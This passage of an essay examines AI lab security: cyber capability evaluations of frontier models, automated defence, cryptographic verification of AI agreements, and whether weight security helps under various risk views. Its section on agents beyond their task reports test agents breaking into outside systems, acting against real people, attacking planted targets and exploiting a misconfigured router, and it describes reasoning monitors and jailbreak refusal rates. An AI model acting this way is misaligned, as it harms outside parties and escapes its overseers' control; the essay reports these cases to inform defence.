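OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra three months before the AISI result, when it classified the model in *Path to Astra* (2026) as its first with a Critical level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

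Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

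OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it extrapolated a little by claiming "many" critical systems on the evidence of a browser and an operating system. But it also delayed part of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it had no obvious reason to do if it doubted the capability. The security firm Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's success rate on challenges rated Hard was 17 per cent and Astra's was 39 per cent, and that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

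### What automated defence can do

The best-documented test of automated defence is a two-year contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven finalists together found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at about $152 per repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws.

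This is impressive progress, but 27 of the 70 flaws were still unrepaired at the end, and an attacker may need only one. The contest also didn't cover what happens after a repair, when somebody has to check that it doesn't break anything and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair or monitor.

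The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted this bottleneck in 2025. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he worried that AI would reveal far more weaknesses than people could sort through and fix. He expected "quite a painful correction" for organisations that couldn't use AI to defend themselves, and a far better situation afterwards. Schneier's forecast was nearly the same, but Whitehouse added that some organisations would suffer more than others.

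How long the bad period lasts depends on how far behind attackers are. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can search for flaws before criminals have anything as good. The Firefox team did this with Mythos. AISI found that one of the better open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore have a few months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and that time is shrinking.

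Developers can lengthen it by making models refuse to help attackers. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so real attackers would probably do worse. The same safeguards hinder defenders, and OpenAI admitted that at launch they would interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. It gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first.

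Schneier was right that machines would become good at finding flaws, and seven years later the software industry seems to be in the bad period he predicted. Nobody can yet tell whether the improvement he expected will follow. Even if it does, better programming tools can't stop a company from giving too many employees administrator passwords.

Zabel and Muehlhauser also reported a larger forecast, that automated hacking could transform the world. This has not happened so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The British attack kept some of the department's online services down for days. These attacks are serious, but their effects are far smaller than those of the industrial revolution.

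### Proving something without revealing it

The third research use addresses a problem of trust. Suppose two AI developers agree to cap the computing power used to train any model. Each wants to know that the other is keeping the agreement, but neither will open its files to a rival.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, Vera is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Pat claims that one is red and the other green. Vera puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Pat says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Vera can be almost certain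 that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

Cryptographers can prove a fact about a calculation without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its training records, which commits it to those records without showing them. It could then prove that the records with that fingerprint add up to less than an agreed limit. The main practical difficulty is that producing such a proof about an AI model has typically taken hundreds or thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself.

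Zabel and Muehlhauser also listed secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result from figures they keep private. Suppose three developers want to know how much computing power they use in total. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Private figure |
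|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 14 | −3 | −6 | 5 |
| Developer B | 2 | 11 | −5 | 8 |
| Developer C | −7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | −1 | 25 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that total. The three totals make 25, the correct answer, and nobody has learned anyone else's figure. (Real systems use a kind of clock arithmetic, so that a single piece gives nothing away.)

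The weakness is that developer C could have used 2 instead of 12, and the sum would have looked just as valid. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem, since a proof about a developer's records can't detect a second data centre that the developer left out of them. Cryptography can show that somebody calculated correctly, but someone still has to establish that the inputs were true and complete.

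The other two techniques on the list are differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any individual, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

### From splitting a model to checking the chips

As an example of such work, Zabel and Muehlhauser cited *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, a 2018 paper by Miljan Martic and colleagues at DeepMind. Martic and colleagues wanted several parties to control a model jointly, so that none could use it alone. The paper is an odd choice because they judged secure multi-party computation and a related form of encryption too slow for training large networks, and proposed dividing the model's weights among the parties instead.

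A party might cheat by retraining the missing part of the model from its own share. Martic and colleagues measured how much training this would take, using image-recognition models and agents that played video games. The missing part was harder to recover in the game-playing agents. The difficulty depended more on the type of the missing weights and their position in the network than on their number. The researchers concluded that splitting might work in some cases where training is very expensive. It would help partners who own a model together, but it wouldn't let an outsider check how a developer uses its computers.

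In 2020, Miles Brundage, whose thinking had inspired the passage in the 2019 essay, led a large group that took up that question more directly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended ways for developers to make claims that others could check, including secure hardware and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each AI chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained the fingerprints. The sample can be small. If a developer uses 5 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60), whether the developer owns ten thousand chips or a million. The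 scheme works only for chips inspectors know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track who buys them.

By 2025 there was a fairly detailed plan for verifying AI agreements, but little working equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six approaches that states could combine, from security features inside chips to whistleblower protections, and found that many of the technologies still had to be built or properly tested.

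In June 2026 80,000 Hours listed verification and hardware among the areas of AI security with the worst shortages of people. One proposal was for chips to prove their identity and location to a registry. Each chip would sign messages with its own secret key, so engineers would also have to stop a government from extracting the key and forging the signatures. Much of this work is closer to making a tamper-proof seal than to proving a theorem about a hidden calculation.

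These verification methods need an agreement to verify. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that he hoped for a global agreement on AI and would put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. If governments negotiated an agreement soon, they would probably have to rely at first on human inspectors and intelligence agencies to verify it.

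### Agents that went beyond their task

The attackers in the 2019 essay were all people, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their own agents had got into outside systems during hacking tests. AISI reported another incident in August, in which agents taking such a test acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task.

By 2019, alignment researchers had been discussing for years whether an AI system might escape from its developers. Zabel and Muehlhauser mostly left alignment to those researchers and theft to security teams. That division no longer works. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, and it considers the second risk in its own training as well as in released products.

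All three incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, the research the essay recommended. Testers had good reasons to make the tests realistic. AISI, for example, had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests while they ran, and reconsidered their design. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the NCSC before most testing resumed.

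Security staff used to concentrate on incoming traffic, and now they have to control what goes out as well. They also have less time. Reviewing records after an incident is a reasonable way to investigate an employee who copied some files, but an agent can act on many systems before anyone reads the first alert. In August, Whitehouse said in an NCSC statement that detection after the fact would not be enough, and he asked for real-time oversight and strong safeguards from the outset.

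OpenAI did this with software that checks a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stops the work if it finds any. People may then have to review the action before the model continues. The software also stops legitimate work by mistake, so OpenAI has to keep adjusting it.

Security staff have begun testing the models' conduct too. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model might behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

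The essay covers part of this job, since it called for security experts to help decide which research to pursue. AISI made that kind of decision when it paused its most dangerous tests until its defences were ready, though the danger came from the agents it was testing.

By December it was running the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This was fortunate because a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position, and they used it to reach systems that should have been closed to them.

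## Is better security good whatever one believes about AI?

In 2026 AISI tightened the controls that contain its own test agents, such as live monitoring and limits on internet access. These controls would also hinder a human thief, so someone who fears runaway AI and someone who fears foreign spies could want the same security budget. Supporters of security careers argue from this overlap that if the work looks good under many views about AI, a person can choose it without first deciding which view is right.

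### How the argument developed

Zabel and Muehlhauser did not argue in 2019 that better security is good whatever one believes about AI, but Bloomfield came closer in the career review that reached the forum in January 2023. Bloomfield considered security "a safe option" compared with other technology jobs, because preventing attacks generally makes the world safer even when nobody knows whether the victim does any good. Much of the harm from a break-in can fall on other people, such as customers who trusted the company with their private information.

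Later that year, Karnofsky made a broader claim, calling security "quite robustly important" in an interview that 80,000 Hours has since excerpted. He said he had thought about many ways the future could go well, and in almost all of them, nobody evil stole the AI weights. This held whether people worried about misaligned AI, weapons, or stranger problems such as the mistreatment of minds simulated on a computer.

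Wiblin then suggested a political version to Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at DeepMind and the White House. Security keeps dangerous technology away from terrorists and rival states, which appeals to people who work on national security, and it also appeals to people who worry about extinction. Wiblin guessed that most other people would be neutral at worst, so a broad coalition might form to require very strong security for frontier models. Collins agreed. Neither cited evidence of what the other groups thought.

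Karnofsky's observation supports less than it appears to, because the case for security careers depends on how much more likely a good future becomes if nobody steals the weights. Almost every good future also contains no large asteroid impact, but that doesn't make asteroid defence a top career.

Suppose theft happens in half of all possible futures. An optimist about alignment thinks that 20 per cent of the futures without theft go well, and 1 per cent of those with it. A pessimist thinks the figures are 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. For both of them, about 95 per cent of the good futures are free of theft, as Karnofsky said. But preventing all theft would raise the chance of a good future from 10.5 to 20 per cent for the optimist, a gain of 9.5 percentage points, and from 1.05 to 2 per cent for the pessimist, a gain of 0.95 points. They agree that security helps, but the pessimist may still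 do more good in a different career.

### Six views about the main danger

Ladish explained in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* why someone worried about misalignment should care about theft. Most plans for handling a possibly misaligned system require its developer to be very careful. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research, but the same systems could also work on making AI more powerful. Ladish doubted that a state under enough pressure to steal such a system would then use it cautiously.

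The risk of misuse is a more direct reason for better security. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars, which it could do because it had the weights. RAND warned that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the argument in terms of national rivalry. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that without secure weights "we're just building AGI for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and perhaps for North Korea. He added that security was critical for preventing AI catastrophes, so he was appealing to more than one camp.

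The case is less clear for people with other worries.

| View | What stronger laboratory security does | Does it look good? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI is the main danger | Gives a careful developer more time and helps contain the AI system | Yes, unless it makes the race fiercer |
| Misuse is the main danger | Stops thieves from removing a model's safeguards | Yes, until an open-weight model is just as capable |
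| A rival state must not win the race | Protects the leader's advantage | Yes |
| A few people could use AI to seize power | Can restrain a company's leaders or hide what they are doing | Depends on who controls it |
| Powerful models should be open | Prevents tampering, but also keeps closed models closed | Slightly, unless the law demands secrecy |
| Frontier laboratories should not exist | Protects the public from thieves, but also protects the laboratories' business | Mixed |

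### Security can make winning worth more

Someone who worries only about misaligned AI might still oppose stronger security if it encourages developers to race. A short forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that when the loser of a race between states can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief lead and losing isn't so bad. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening. The post calls this effect plausible but doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

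Suppose racing raises a state's chance of building AGI first from 50 to 70 per cent, and that for each month only one state has AGI, that state gains 5 points and its rival loses 5. Racing then gains the state an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for every month the lead lasts. If the drawbacks of racing amount to 10 points, racing isn't worthwhile when thieves will end the lead after a month. It is well worthwhile when good security makes the lead last a year, because the gain is then 24 points.

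Jordan's *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* made a similar argument using two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If nobody could steal a model, the first developer could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous.

But Jordan noticed a problem with this argument. State hackers could almost certainly steal from the leading laboratories already, so by this reasoning nobody should have invested much in them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Jordan admitted to being confused. A likely explanation is that investors expect to earn money from customers, and a Chinese agency with a stolen copy wouldn't necessarily take those customers away. If so, a bit more security will hardly affect how much companies invest. Governments may behave differently, since they care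 more about keeping a military advantage.

Jordan conceded that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly fear misuse. Even then, a company that knows it can't protect a dangerous model may decide not to build it, and better security would weaken that deterrent.

### Secrecy, and who gets to check the developers

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide it for months because they feared competitors, public anger and a forced shutdown. That would leave only a few dozen people responsible for making sure the system was trustworthy. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts in case they leaked. A president who already supported the project would at first see a whistleblower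 as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that the people in charge believed to be aligned. Even if they were lucky and the system was aligned, they would have the power to take over the government.

He used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

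He still didn't want terrorists to have the weights. As a compromise, he proposed that developers publish what their best systems can do, along with a document, called a safety case, explaining why they believe a system isn't endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models that companies use internally.

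*AI 2040 transparency plan*, published in July 2026, develops this compromise for a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It compares four arrangements, from almost complete openness to a ban on large-scale AI research. All four require model weights that even a state can't steal.

It recommends making nearly all algorithms, code and experiments public immediately. The weights would stay in data centres that could send out only about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. At that speed, a model the size of GPT-3 (350 gigabytes) would take four days to leak even if a thief used the whole connection.

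Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect the weights, but thought it more urgent for laboratories to guard their algorithms. The AI 2040 plan doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret. It guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal, 47 per cent if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay on site and send nothing out. It calls these estimates very rough and says its writers aren't security experts.

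Advocates of openness accept the extra leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret AI projects. If AI companies' employees are the only experts who can see the evidence, officials have to rely on advice from people with a conflict of interest. Openness would also reduce the incentive to race, since a company gains little from a new algorithm if its competitors see it immediately. This partly answers the objection that secure weights give companies more reason to race.

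These camps therefore agree about securing weights but not algorithms. Zabel and Muehlhauser's phrase "AI-related intellectual property" covered both, which made security seem less controversial than it is.

Guarding the weights also hinders safety research. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments or use particular tools. They may also be unable to export much data from an experiment because the data might reveal too much about the weights. These restrictions would slow the search for flaws in a model's safeguards as well as work to make the model more capable.

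METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It wanted companies to secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models, and to disclose dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether to continue development. Companies can disclose these things without revealing everything about a model.

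### Protecting a model from its owners

Security usually protects an organisation from outsiders and junior staff, but Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* is about threats from the people in charge. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, worries that a head of state or chief executive could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, give AI systems secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. The leader might demand such exclusive access "on security or productivity grounds".

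Forethought nevertheless recommends strong information security. It would help stop anyone from tampering with a model to give it a secret loyalty, or from using a version without safeguards. It has to work against senior executives too. For example, a laboratory could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training data, even one the chief executive requests.

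But the chief executive can usually dismiss the security team. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks some would survive, including government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces. An engineer who wants to prevent a coup should therefore ask whether anyone outside the company would find out if its leaders switched off her controls.

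*The coup that arrived early* (2026) applies Forethought's argument to Glasswing, the arrangement through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. It accepts that the intentions behind Glasswing appear genuine, but argues that exclusive access is a risk even if nobody currently means harm, because a small coalition controls abilities that Forethought considers useful for a coup.

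Releasing Mythos to everyone would have helped criminals too, so Anthropic had a good reason to restrict it. The restriction also seems to have kept its ability to build cyberattack tools exclusive for only about five months, until Zhipu released an open-weight model. It would be more worrying if one group stayed years ahead.

Concern about theft can also be used to argue for merging the leading Western developers into one project that is easier to guard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the security benefit unclear. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, but it wouldn't necessarily have fewer components, and it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. The merger would certainly leave the West with only one AGI project, and that project would work more closely with the US government. Someone who fears concentrated power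 could therefore support better security at several companies and still oppose the merger.

### Does security mean closed models?

A developer who prefers closed models can cite security as a respectable reason to keep them closed. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* similarly argues that calling a model too dangerous to release is "great marketing" for the company selling it. The larger risk, it argues, is that people will rely on these models for knowledge, and an authoritarian-minded government might treat some versions of the truth as a security threat.

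A supporter of open models can still want laboratories to be secure, since thieves rarely publish what they steal. Developers of open models also need to protect training runs from tampering, because anything harmful an intruder hides in the training data affects everyone who downloads the model. This protection is useful whether or not the company publishes its weights.

Wiblin and Collins's coalition would be harder to hold together once governments began writing the rules. Karnofsky wanted minimum security standards for anyone training frontier models, and said that governments should "arguably" treat all AI models as top-secret information, which would prevent anyone from publishing them. So a supporter of open models might welcome a company's decision to keep its own weights secret but strongly oppose a law requiring every company to do so.

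### False comfort and paper security

Wiblin, playing devil's advocate, asked Karnofsky whether better security might give false comfort, since a rich state could still afford to steal the model. The 2019 footnote on lead time strengthens this worry, because leaders who wrongly feel safe would spend longer on testing.

Karnofsky expected the opposite. He thought that if companies employed lots of excellent security people and all of them said a model wasn't safe, everyone would feel less secure than when nobody really knew. This is a good reply as long as the experts are free to speak and somebody listens to them. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticise safety cases in public would help with that.

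Companies' published plans are not very reassuring. In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It judged that they planned to reach only SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale when their AI became powerful. OpenAI didn't say which attackers its standard was meant to stop. Google DeepMind named security levels but gave no details, and described its measures as recommendations.

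Anthropic was more specific, but its standard exempted insiders who could request access to systems that handle the weights. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic added this exemption at the last minute, presumably because it couldn't otherwise meet a standard its own policy required. The exemption matters a lot because an outsider who hacks such an employee's account gets the same access.

All three policies also allowed a company to relax its safeguards, or not adopt them, if its competitors didn't take similar precautions. AI Lab Watch pointed out that companies can't easily prove how secure they are, so each may suspect the others of skimping on security. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that tightens security on its own slows its research and products, while one that gets hacked may face no commercial consequences if the public never finds out.

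This makes compliance theatre a real risk for AI companies. It is a more serious problem than the one Bloomfield warns about, that many security jobs achieve little. Such a job wastes the engineer's time, but a useless security programme that convinces a regulator could help a company get permission to build something it can't protect.

More openness wouldn't automatically solve this. AI 2040 acknowledges that it might encourage "safety theater", because companies would have less reason to study their models' bad behaviour if they couldn't hide embarrassing results. Outside auditors who try to break in would be more useful than a company's assurances or a large number of public documents.

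### What an individual can do about these objections

Security staff who consider a laboratory reckless can work instead for a biosecurity group, a government institute or a more careful developer. This is a good reason to choose an employer carefully, but refusing a job at the reckless laboratory has little effect on it. If Ana turns down the job and Ben takes it, the laboratory loses only the difference in what they would contribute, so most of the benefit comes from what Ana does elsewhere.

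She can also work on the conflict between security and oversight. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would need access to powerful models without being able to copy them, and auditors need to inspect computing records without carrying away trade secrets. Both are security problems, as is much of the verification work that 80,000 Hours now recommends. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a list of governance measures that includes making model weights and algorithmic secrets hard to steal, placing auditors inside AI companies, and protecting whistleblowers. A government could adopt all of them, but inspectors would need access that a strict security team might want to refuse.

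The case for better security therefore holds up well whichever AI danger is most serious. Keeping outsiders away from model weights helps with misalignment, misuse and rivalry between states, and AI 2040 recommends it even though it favors publishing almost everything else. The case also holds up fairly well if AGI takes much longer than expected, because companies will still hold private data and dangerous models. If AGI never arrives, Schneier's advice to secure ordinary devices was probably better, but an engineer who chose AI security can move to other work.

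The case for better security is much weaker for someone who thinks that the leading developers, or their secrecy, are the main danger. To them, whether security work helps or does harm depends on the job. Kokotajlo imagined a security team using AI to monitor the company's network and work out which employees might be leaking. The same software could catch both a spy planning to sell the weights and an engineer planning to tell the public that the model failed its safety tests.
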